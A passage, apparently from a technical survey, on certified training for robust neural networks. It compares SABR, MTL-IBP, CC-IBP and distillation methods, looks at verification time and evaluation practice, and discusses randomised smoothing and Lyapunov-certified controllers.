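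None of these combined losses is sound, because each relies on an attack that may miss the worst case. If the attack on the two-neuron network gets stuck at (−0.5, 0), both neurons are off throughout SABR's small box at λ = 0.1, so the SABR loss is 0.079. The MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.01 is 0.092. Both are below the true worst-case loss of 0.474. SABR also gives the incoming weights no gradient at this point, while MTL-IBP gives them a small one because its interval term covers the full box.

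A training loss below 0.693 therefore no longer proves that an image is safe. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier computes them separately, on the finished network and over the full box.

But the finished network may need a much stronger verifier than the one in the training loss. De Palma and colleagues tested their CC-IBP networks with three levels of verification:

| Dataset and radius | Intervals | Intervals and CROWN | Branch and bound |
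|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.30% | 96.37% | 98.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval bounds certify no test images, even though the training loss included them. Training with them still helped, because it made the network simple enough to verify with branch and bound.

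### Is the closest approximation the best?

Müller and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both attribute their methods' success to how closely the training loss approximates the true worst-case loss. Mao and colleagues measured the approximation error on a small convolutional network. SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. TAPS also had the highest certified accuracy of the three.

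De Palma and colleagues tested the explanation by varying α. As a stand-in for the true worst-case loss, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds per margin on 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images. They then compared the α whose training loss was closest to this value with the α that gave the lowest sum of ordinary and branch-and-bound losses. These are the test accuracies at 2/255:

| Loss | Closest approximation: natural / certified | Lowest held-out losses: natural / certified |
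|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 81.93% / 61.12% | 79.95% / 63.70% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.86% / 62.43% | 79.26% / 63.33% |
| SABR | 81.48% / 60.01% | 79.69% / 63.33% |

The closest approximation to the worst-case loss certified fewer images than the best settings in every case. It also gave higher natural accuracy, so part of the difference reflects a tradeoff between natural and certified accuracy. The best settings overestimated the worst-case loss at a perturbation radius of 2/255, but at 8/255 their training losses were below the branch-and-bound loss.

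Another result is harder to reconcile with the usual explanation of SABR. For the 2/255 network in the table, De Palma and colleagues computed the SABR loss at a radius of 4.2/255, so the small box could lie well outside the target box. The network still had slightly higher natural and certified accuracy than Müller and colleagues' original. A good small box therefore doesn't have to contain the worst allowed input.

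A likely reason is that the training loss also has to make the network easy to verify. Some overestimation helps with this, because training on an exact loss would not favor networks with tighter bounds.

### How much weight to put on the bound

The best MTL-IBP weight in CTBENCH was 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues chose similar values:

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
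|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

At 8/255, branch and bound certifies little beyond what intervals already can, so training must produce tight interval bounds, which requires a much larger weight on the interval loss. At 2/255, a small weight is enough because the interval loss is very large and the verifier can compensate for looser bounds.

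For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, researchers shift the balance further towards the attack. Müller and colleagues multiply the interval bounds by 0.8 before each ReLU, while De Palma and colleagues search for attacks at 4.2/255 but compute the bounds at 2/255. The same α can have a different effect without these changes, so anyone copying a published value should check for them.

If the weight α on the bound is too small, natural and adversarial accuracy are high, but certified accuracy is far below adversarial accuracy. The network has many unstable neurons, and the verifier often runs out of time. If α is too large, natural accuracy is low, certified and adversarial accuracy are almost equal, and interval bounds certify nearly as many images as branch and bound does. The remedy is then to lower α.

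Melis and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet for a related loss. As they lowered the weight, natural and adversarial accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. They had chosen their search ranges by watching these three accuracies, the share of unstable neurons, and the share of images they could certify with intervals.

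Kaulen and colleagues tuned with a faster, less precise verifier because branch and bound takes too long for a broad search. This biases the choice towards a larger α, so it is worth running branch and bound on a few candidates with smaller values of α before choosing one. Kaulen and colleagues also found that several settings interact, so the best α can change with the learning rate, the schedule or the attack.

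The attack is essential at the small radius. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked image with the unchanged one in CC-IBP and raised α to compensate, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 63.78% to 38.80%. A single-step attack reached 62.94%, so even a weak attack gave most of the benefit. At 8/255, the single-step attack did slightly better than eight-step PGD (35.27% against 35.17%), and removing the attack lowered certified accuracy by only two points.

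### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Even a well-tuned mixture is less accurate on unchanged images than a PGD-trained network. De Palma tries to recover some of the lost accuracy through knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher is a PGD-trained network with the same architecture, and its weights stay fixed.

The student imitates the teacher's features, the activations just before the last linear layer. De Palma would ideally minimize the largest squared distance between the student's features at any input in the box and the teacher's features at the unchanged image. That maximum is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, so the method, CC-Dist, mixes an attack and a bound here too.

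For each feature, let h_adv be the student's value at the attacked input, l and u its interval bounds, and t the teacher's value. CC-Dist computes

> l′ = (1 − α)·h_adv + α·l
>
> u′ = (1 − α)·h_adv + α·u
>
> R = Σ max( (l′ − t)², (u′ − t)² ), where the sum is over the features.

The training loss is the CC-IBP loss plus β·R, with the same α in both parts. In nearly all experiments, β is 5 divided by the number of features, so the added term is five times the average penalty per feature.

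For example, take h1 in the two-neuron network, with an attacked value of 1, interval bounds of 0 and 1.8, and a teacher value of 0.9. At α = 0.01, l′ is 0.99 and u′ is 1.008, so the penalty is 0.108², or about 0.012. At α = 0.5, l′ is 0.5 and u′ is 1.4, so the penalty is 0.25. A small α therefore mostly makes the student match the teacher at the attacked input, while a larger one also narrows the range of its features.

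De Palma trained each network six times and reports these averages:

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP: natural / certified | CC-Dist: natural / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

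On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation improved natural accuracy by 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.9, both more than the variation between runs. At 8/255, it improved natural accuracy by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

Branch and bound can certify almost none of the teacher's predictions. At 2/255, one teacher had a natural accuracy of 88.23% and a certified accuracy of 1.2% on the first 500 test images. Its student had a natural accuracy of 81.55% and a certified accuracy of 64.4% on the same 500 images. The bounds in the student's training loss therefore make its robustness provable, while the teacher contributes features that are useful for classification and resistant to attacks. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results.

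De Palma attributes the weaker gains at 8/255 to how much the teacher and student differ. The teacher's natural accuracy there was 78.16% and the student's was 55.13%, a gap of 23 points, compared with under seven at 2/255. A student that needs tight bounds over a large box may be unable to reproduce the teacher's features. Distillation also raised the natural accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R by 1.4 to 1.8 points at 2/255. At 8/255, De Palma tried it on SABR and MTL-IBP and found no clear improvement.

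### Imitating probabilities instead of features

Melis and colleagues use the teacher's predicted probabilities in their method, AD-CERT. Its loss is

> (1 − α)·KL( teacher at the unchanged image ‖ student at the attacked image ) + α·L(v̄),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label.

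These softer labels limit how large a margin the student needs. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 90% and another class 5%, the ideal gap between the student's logits for those classes is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, but they don't test that explanation separately.

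The student has to be trained on attacked images. In a test at 2/255 without interval bounds, a student trained to match the teacher only on unchanged images reached 30.72% adversarial accuracy, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. Matching the teacher's probabilities on attacked images raised the student's adversarial accuracy to 73.62%.

With the interval bound included, AD-CERT reached 79.21% natural and 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. That is 0.65 points more certified accuracy and 2.4 points less natural accuracy than De Palma's averages for CC-Dist. AD-CERT doesn't meet the definition of an expressive loss, because its first term isn't the adversarial loss, so its results are evidence against treating expressivity as a requirement.

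Melis and colleagues reported a much larger advantage for AD-CERT after re-running CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings and teacher. At 2/255, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.20% and CC-Dist reached 59.80%, 4.6 points below the average De Palma reported for CC-Dist. The re-run CC-Dist network had a higher adversarial accuracy than AD-CERT's (69.97% against 68.38%), so its lower certified accuracy probably came from bounds that were too loose rather than a less robust network. Melis and colleagues acknowledged that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap.

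Their results at 8/255 are more consistent. Over three runs of each method, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy and CC-Dist 34.68%, with almost identical natural accuracy. AD-CERT also did better with each of four teachers. But De Palma's own CC-Dist runs averaged 35.05% certified and 55.18% natural accuracy, while AD-CERT's natural accuracy was 53.76%. AD-CERT is the better starting point if certified accuracy matters most, and CC-Dist is better if a point or two of natural accuracy matters more than a fraction of a point of certified accuracy.

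## Judging the trained network: accuracy, proof and verification time

A fair test of a finished network starts with the cheapest check and moves to a more expensive one only for the images still in doubt:

1. Classify the unchanged image. If the answer is wrong, stop.
2. Attack the image. If an attack changes the prediction, the network isn't robust there.
3. Compute interval bounds, then bounds from a linear relaxation such as CROWN-IBP. If either shows that every margin is negative, the image has its certificate.
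4. Run branch and bound on whatever remains, up to a fixed time limit.

Each correctly classified image is either proved robust, broken by an attack, or left undecided. Undecided images count towards adversarial accuracy but not certified accuracy, so a certified accuracy is hard to interpret without the verifier's time limit. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. They attacked the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, and the certified ones with PGD plus the verifier's own search for counterexamples. They judge the two attacks similar in strength, with the second slightly stronger on certified networks.

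### What the three accuracies show

These are the CIFAR-10 results for CNN7, in the order natural / adversarial / certified accuracy:

| Training | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% / 72.41% / ≈0 | 78.71% / 35.93% / ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49% / 56.10% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.48% / 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.28% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.77% / 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 65.56% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 36.11% / 35.34% |
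| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 67.69% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 36.02% / 35.41% |

The difference between the last two numbers is the share of undecided images. At 2/255, 11 of the 10,000 test images are undecided for IBP and 328 for MTL-IBP. For PGD, nearly all of the 7,241 images that survived the attacks are undecided.

As in the first section, ≈0 means that MN-BaB could not prove robustness on any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, not that the network is vulnerable. Ten images are weak evidence. If they were a random sample, a network with a certified accuracy of 25% would still have none of them certified about one time in 18. De Palma's test of a similar PGD-trained network on 500 images, which gave 1.2%, is better evidence that the true figure is low.

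### Cheap certificates and expensive ones

For the same networks at 2/255, Mao and colleagues also report how much each certifier could prove:

| Training | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

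The networks' ranking under interval bounds is the reverse of their ranking under branch and bound. After the fast certifiers have run, about 150 images that survived the attacks still lack a proof for the IBP-trained network, compared with about 4,400 for the MTL-IBP network.

MTL-IBP took longer than IBP in both training and verification, though people sometimes describe it as moving time from the first to the second. Training took three times as long, and verifying the finished network took 75 hours instead of 36. The increase in verification time depends on the setting. At 8/255, MTL-IBP networks took about three times as long to verify as IBP networks, while on TinyImageNet the two took about the same time. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, Kaulen and colleagues used a different verifier, α,β-CROWN, on faster hardware. At 2/255, verification took an average of 7 seconds per image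 after IBP training and 47 seconds after MTL-IBP training.

Verification time matters more to a service that certifies every incoming image than to a researcher who verifies a test set once. Such certificates are useful even if an attacker has already altered the image. If the alteration is within ε, the original lies in the box around the altered copy, so a proof for that box shows that both get the same prediction. If the service has only a fraction of a second per image, the IBP or CROWN-IBP network is the better choice at ε = 2/255, although MTL-IBP does better than both in the usual comparison.

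The choice of complete verifier seems to matter much less. Mao and colleagues ran a second one, OVAL, on a CIFAR-10 network at each radius. At 2/255, both verifiers certified 6,436 images, and 15 others had a certificate from only one. At 8/255, there were nine such images. The two tools rely on similar principles, so both could still miss the same provable cases.

### Comparing curves instead of points

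Every method in the tables has settings that trade natural accuracy against certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method can give a misleading ranking. Kaulen and colleagues compare whole trade-off curves instead. A network belongs on the curve (the Pareto front) if no other network trained with the same method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

They found these networks with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. Each method got three searches of 100 training runs per task, covering the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius, the attack and the weight on the bound. During the search, they estimated certified accuracy with intervals, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the networks that looked best, again with 1,000 seconds per image.

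The table compares their results with those from CTBENCH, written as natural / certified accuracy. Each curve contains several networks, and the table shows ones they chose for comparison with earlier results.

| Task | Training | CTBENCH settings | Wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
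| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
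| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

SABR appeared barely better than IBP in the older TinyImageNet figures. With better settings, SABR's certified accuracy is eight points higher, and it comes close to MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of natural accuracy and also gained certified accuracy. Some of the gains for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from including the ordinary loss in the mixture, which recent work had mostly stopped doing.

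The curves also show trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. At 2/255, one IBP network has 69.18% natural and 55.99% certified accuracy, while another has 75.26% and 54.29%. Most users would probably give up 1.7 points of certified accuracy for six points of natural accuracy, but a comparison based on certified accuracy alone would discard the second network.

At the small radii, SABR and MTL-IBP clearly beat the older methods. SABR tends to do better at high natural accuracy, and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined curve, and IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at its high-natural-accuracy end. MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy at this radius, 35.74%. Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% with IBP in 2021, so five years of new methods have added less than one percentage point. Natural accuracy at about that certified accuracy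 has risen more, from 48.94% to around 55%. The results are similar on MNIST at radius 0.3, where Kaulen and colleagues suspect that interval-based training has reached its limit.

### Tuning on the test images

The figures in the table above are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning on the test images. They chose from hundreds of runs, some of which will have scored well by luck.

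As the first section mentioned, their CIFAR-10 results got worse when they tuned on separate images instead. But this experiment may exaggerate the effect, because they set aside a fifth of the training images for tuning. That presumably left fewer for training, which would lower accuracy even without any bias. Retraining with the chosen settings on all 50,000 images would separate the two effects.

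Fast certifiers can rank candidates wrongly during tuning. For the networks they verified fully, Kaulen and colleagues compared the ranking by fast certifiers with the ranking by α,β-CROWN. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.98 for MTL-IBP at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. These figures are rough, since each comes from only about ten networks that were already close in quality, but they fit the earlier finding that fast bounds miss most of what can be proved about MTL-IBP networks at the smaller radius.

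A shorter time limit is a safer way to save computation. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 208 hours with 100 seconds. For SABR, the time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. The paper describes the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give six- to sevenfold. Nearly the same networks ranked best under the shorter limit, although longer limits still raised their certified accuracies slightly. On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be about 250 seconds.

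It therefore makes sense to compare candidates with a short time limit and save the long one for the network that will be used or published. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer limits to certify a few more images.

### Certified networks in the verification contest

One benchmark in this year's VNN-COMP consists entirely of networks from certified training. Konstantin Kaulen proposed it because these networks are now hard enough to verify that verification is holding up further progress. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks, all trained with MTL-IBP. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

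| Task | Network | Natural | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

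The standard CNN7 for 2/255 has higher natural and certified accuracy than any network from certified training in the earlier tables for that task. Its certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but we can't conclude that it is more robust. Counting the undecided images as robust gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy, which is 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one. A faster verifier could therefore reverse their order in certified accuracy.

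For the contest, Kaulen picked ten images per network, including three that had taken α,β-CROWN between 100 and 1,000 seconds and three that it hadn't settled at all. The 60 cases had a combined time limit of six hours, or six minutes each on average. These are the results of the leading tools and one simple baseline:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
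| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |

SuperSimple, the baseline, runs PGD and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without case-splitting. It found as many counterexamples as the winner but proved nothing, so almost all the difficulty in this benchmark is in the proofs. Vibecheck came second overall in the contest too, although its developers wrote it in two months, mostly by directing the AI coding tool Claude Code.

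Kaulen chose hard cases on purpose, so the winner's 63% isn't a typical success rate. α,β-CROWN had left only 5% of the full 60,000 cases undecided.

### Small differences and lucky runs

Two runs of the same method with different random seeds start from different weights and see the images in a different order, so they produce different networks. Mao and colleagues trained each method three times. These are the average certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations:

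| Training | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.32% ± 0.68 | 34.99% ± 0.28 |
| SABR | 63.62% ± 0.22 | 34.97% ± 0.62 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.00% ± 0.37 | 35.23% ± 0.18 |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead of almost nine points over IBP is too large to attribute to chance. At 8/255, the averages differ by about a quarter of a point, and three runs are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

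According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained with three seeds and reported only the best result. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For IBP at 2/255, that would add about 0.6 points. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points across repeated runs and ignore differences smaller than that. Some of their networks were no longer on the trade-off curve when they averaged over three seeds, so a published curve contains some lucky runs.

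The choice of test images adds more uncertainty. With 10,000 images, a certified accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Comparisons between networks on the same images are more precise, because the networks tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. At 2/255, all six methods in CTBENCH certified the same 4,311 images, and all six failed to certify another 2,350. If their failures were independent, we would expect all six to certify 507 images and all six to fail on 35.

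### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most certificates ignore floating-point rounding, as the first section noted. If the margin bound is −0.00001, rounding might be enough to change the prediction.

In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another claimed to disprove it with a point slightly outside the allowed box. This year, Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie strictly inside the box and ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but other tools weren't penalised for claiming a proof. The organisers acknowledge that the result in borderline cases can still depend on how a program carries out the arithmetic.

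Checking a proof is harder than checking a counterexample, because there is no single input to run. Ladner and colleagues hope that future contests can require tools to output proofs that another program can check. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Someone using another verifier can at least count the certificates with margins very close to zero. If there are only a few, rounding is unlikely to change the reported accuracy much.

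Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. The contest recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on one text-classification benchmark. α,β-CROWN had more than 3,000 correct answers and one such faulty answer, on a benchmark whose designers hide counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. A second verifier that doesn't share code with the first is therefore worth running for high-stakes uses.

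### One radius at a time

Most papers certify a network only at the radius used in training. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the highest margin in a box of radius r around the origin is −2.5 + 2r. The network is therefore robust at every radius below 1.25, but a certificate at radius 1 doesn't show how far past 1 it stays robust.

A certificate also holds at smaller radii, because a smaller box lies inside the larger one. Networks trained at large radii are still not a good choice for small ones. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network trained for 8/255 has a certified accuracy between 35.41%, its certified accuracy at 8/255, and 54.28%, its natural accuracy. The network trained for 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 64.41% at that radius.

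An evaluation should include several radii if the exact size of the input changes is unknown. A steep fall in certified accuracy just beyond the training radius would suggest that the guarantee depends heavily on that radius. The evaluation should also include attacks at the same radii, because branch and bound may time out more often as the box grows, and certified accuracy could then fall because of the verifier rather than the network.

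### Does certified training help against attacks?

Some users don't need proofs and only want the network to withstand attacks. For them, the relevant comparison is between adversarial accuracies. The last column gives the best of the six certified methods in CTBENCH:

| Task | PGD | EDAC | Best certified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.95% | 98.58% (TAPS) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 95.02% | 94.66% (TAPS) |
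| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 72.42% | 67.69% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.93% | 42.48% | 36.11% (SABR) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 33.16% | 28.49% (MTL-IBP) |

Mao and colleagues point out that certified training beats PGD at the two large radii. On CIFAR-10, however, the lead is only 0.18 points, and SABR's natural accuracy is 26 points lower than PGD's. EDAC, the stronger adversarial method, beats every certified method on all five tasks. It also leads PGD by more than six points at 8/255, which suggests PGD was a weak baseline there, perhaps because the network had overfitted to attacks on its training images.

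The table may underestimate how well networks trained with these losses can resist attacks, because their settings were chosen for certified accuracy. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tuned for resistance to attacks instead. They found that adding interval bounds to single-step adversarial training can prevent catastrophic overfitting, and that in some cases the result comes close to multi-step training. This is useful because catastrophic overfitting is otherwise hard to avoid at large radii, though it is a narrower benefit than beating a well-tuned multi-step method.

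Later methods have narrowed the gap at 2/255 but not closed it. The network that Melis and colleagues distilled with CC-Dist reached 69.97%, compared with 72.41% for plain PGD training. Adversarial training remains the better choice if attacks are the only concern.

Adversarial accuracy is less reliable for the PGD-trained network than for the MTL-IBP network, though. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's true robust accuracy is guaranteed to lie between 64.41% and 67.69%, so a better attack could lower its score by at most 3.3 points. The PGD-trained network's score has almost no proven lower bound. Its lead over MTL-IBP would disappear if a new attack broke another 5% of the test images, although the record of PGD training makes this unlikely.

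Mao and colleagues also tested the MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption absent from their training data, such as blur and noise. Certified training often improved accuracy over ordinary training, but both certified and adversarial training failed on changes in brightness. Brightening an image shifts all its pixels together, often by more than the radius, and a certificate for a small box doesn't cover images outside it.

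### Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing

Two other approaches avoid most of the verification time, but their guarantees usually cover images within a set straight-line (ℓ2) distance of the original, rather than images in which each pixel changes by at most a set amount.

A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit K on how much a margin can change per unit of distance, so a margin of −m stays negative within a distance of m/K. Certifying an image takes only one forward pass because K is the same for every image.

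The usual way to find K is to multiply limits for the individual layers. In the two-neuron network, each layer can stretch distances by at most √2, so K is 2. At the origin the margin is −2.5, so the prediction is safe within a distance of 2.5/2 = 1.25. The corners of the box of radius 1 are about 1.41 away, so this certificate doesn't cover the whole box. If changes are measured by their largest entry instead, the layer limits are 1.8 and 2, so K is 3.6. The margin bound for the box is then 3.6 − 2.5 = 1.1, the same as the interval bound. Like intervals, multiplying layer limits can miss the cancellation between the two neurons.

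Randomised smoothing, which Mao and colleagues credit to Cohen and colleagues (2019), works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the answer is safe within a distance of

> σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where p, which must be above one half, is the probability of the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The certificate applies to the vote, not to a single run of the classifier. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because p is an estimate from a finite number of copies.

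This formula makes it hard to certify a box in many dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of the box are 0.43 from the centre at a radius of 2/255 and 1.74 at 8/255. With σ = 0.5, the most common answer must get at least 81% of the votes to cover the smaller box and 99.975% to cover the larger one. More noise lowers both thresholds but makes the images harder to classify.

Mao and colleagues compared their networks with Lyu and colleagues' (2024) adaptive form of smoothing. At the lowest noise level, smoothing had a natural accuracy of 79.21%, about the same as MTL-IBP at 2/255, but it certified only 48.79% of the images at that radius, compared with 64.41% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, smoothing's best certified accuracy was 14.57%, less than half of IBP's.

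Smoothing has the advantage for straight-line distances. A typical task is to certify all changes up to a distance of 1. One pixel could change by 1, its entire range, so the smallest box that contains all these changes covers every possible image. Interval bounds for that box can't prove anything useful. The deterministic methods for straight-line distance that Mao and colleagues discuss work only on very small networks, one of them with 192 hidden neurons. Someone choosing between these approaches should therefore first decide which changes an attacker could make, because high certified accuracy for one set of changes may be weak evidence of certified accuracy for another.

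## Controllers, text and large models: where bounds can be used and where only attacks can

Certified training needs an explicit set of allowed inputs, an output property that can be written as an inequality, and bounds that stay useful through every layer. Small image classifiers meet all three conditions. The allowed inputs form a box around each image, the property is that every wrong class scores lower than the correct one, and training can keep the interval bounds tight. Many neural controllers and some text classifiers also meet the conditions, but large language models don't.

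### Controllers that provably settle

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action. The machine's equations then give the next state. For a drone that should hover, a useful guarantee is that it returns to hovering from every state in some region, called the region of attraction.

The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy: it is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train the controller and V together. They want the following to hold for every state x in a chosen box B where V(x) is below a threshold ρ:

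> V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and the next state is also in B.

The states in B with V below ρ form the region of attraction. A step from any of them lowers V, so the next state is also in the region and the same reasoning applies to it. With κ = 0.1, the verifier therefore only has to check a single step to guarantee that V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

A single bound over all of B is extremely loose because B covers every state of interest. Suppose a machine has one input x, its controller halves x at each step, and V = |x|. With κ = 0.1, the proof requires 0.5x − 0.9x to be negative for positive x, which is true because it equals −0.4x. But intervals bound the two terms separately. For x between 0.2 and 1, they give an upper bound of 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, which is too loose to prove that the expression is negative. Splitting the range at 0.6 lowers the bound to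 −0.04 for the upper half, which is enough, and to 0.12 for the lower half, which is not. Two more splits, at 0.4 and 0.3, complete the proof for this range. Linear relaxations would cancel the x terms here, but they leave similar errors when the equations are nonlinear.

Shi and colleagues build this splitting into training, in a method they call CT-BaB:

1. Divide B into a grid of smaller boxes.
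2. Use CROWN-IBP to bound the worst violation in each box.
3. Update the controller and V to lower the bounds that are still positive.
4. After each epoch, halve every box that still has a positive bound, in whichever direction gives the lowest loss.

The loss also includes a small PGD term. Another term penalises overly large values of V at randomly chosen states, because training could otherwise satisfy the property by shrinking the region of attraction to almost nothing.

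Trying every direction in step 4 requires computing 12 new bounds per box for a drone with six inputs, but would require 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. The drone's training set grew from 46,336 boxes to 29 million, yet training took only 1.5 hours.

The table compares CT-BaB with an earlier method by Yang and colleagues (2024), which trains on counterexamples found by attacks. In the partly observed systems, the controller receives only sensor readings, so the errors in its estimate of the state count as extra inputs.

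| System | Inputs | Verification time: counterexamples / CT-BaB | Total time: counterexamples / CT-BaB | Growth in region of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s / 1.8 s | 8.9 min / 1.7 min | 2.1× |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s / 3.0 s | 13.1 min / 3.4 min | 1.1× |
| Pendulum, partly observed | 4 | 94 s / 5.3 s | 8.8 min / 11.9 min | 2.0× |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1.1 h / 49 s | 1.24 h / 1.51 h | 16.5× |
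| Planar drone, partly observed | 8 | 8.9 h / 0.8 h | 9.0 h / 2.8 h | 164× |

CT-BaB's verification times depend on passing the boxes from training to the verifier, which then doesn't have to find useful splits again. Without these boxes, verification of the largest system had not finished after 12 hours. The comparison is less one-sided on total time, where counterexample training is faster on two of the five systems, although with smaller regions of attraction.

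The certified region covers 88% of B for the pendulum, but only about 1% for the six-input drone and about 0.1% for the eight-input one. Comparing volumes exaggerates the decline, since a region 46% as wide as B in each of six directions fills only 1% of it. Still, both drones lack a proof for most of the states their designers consider relevant.

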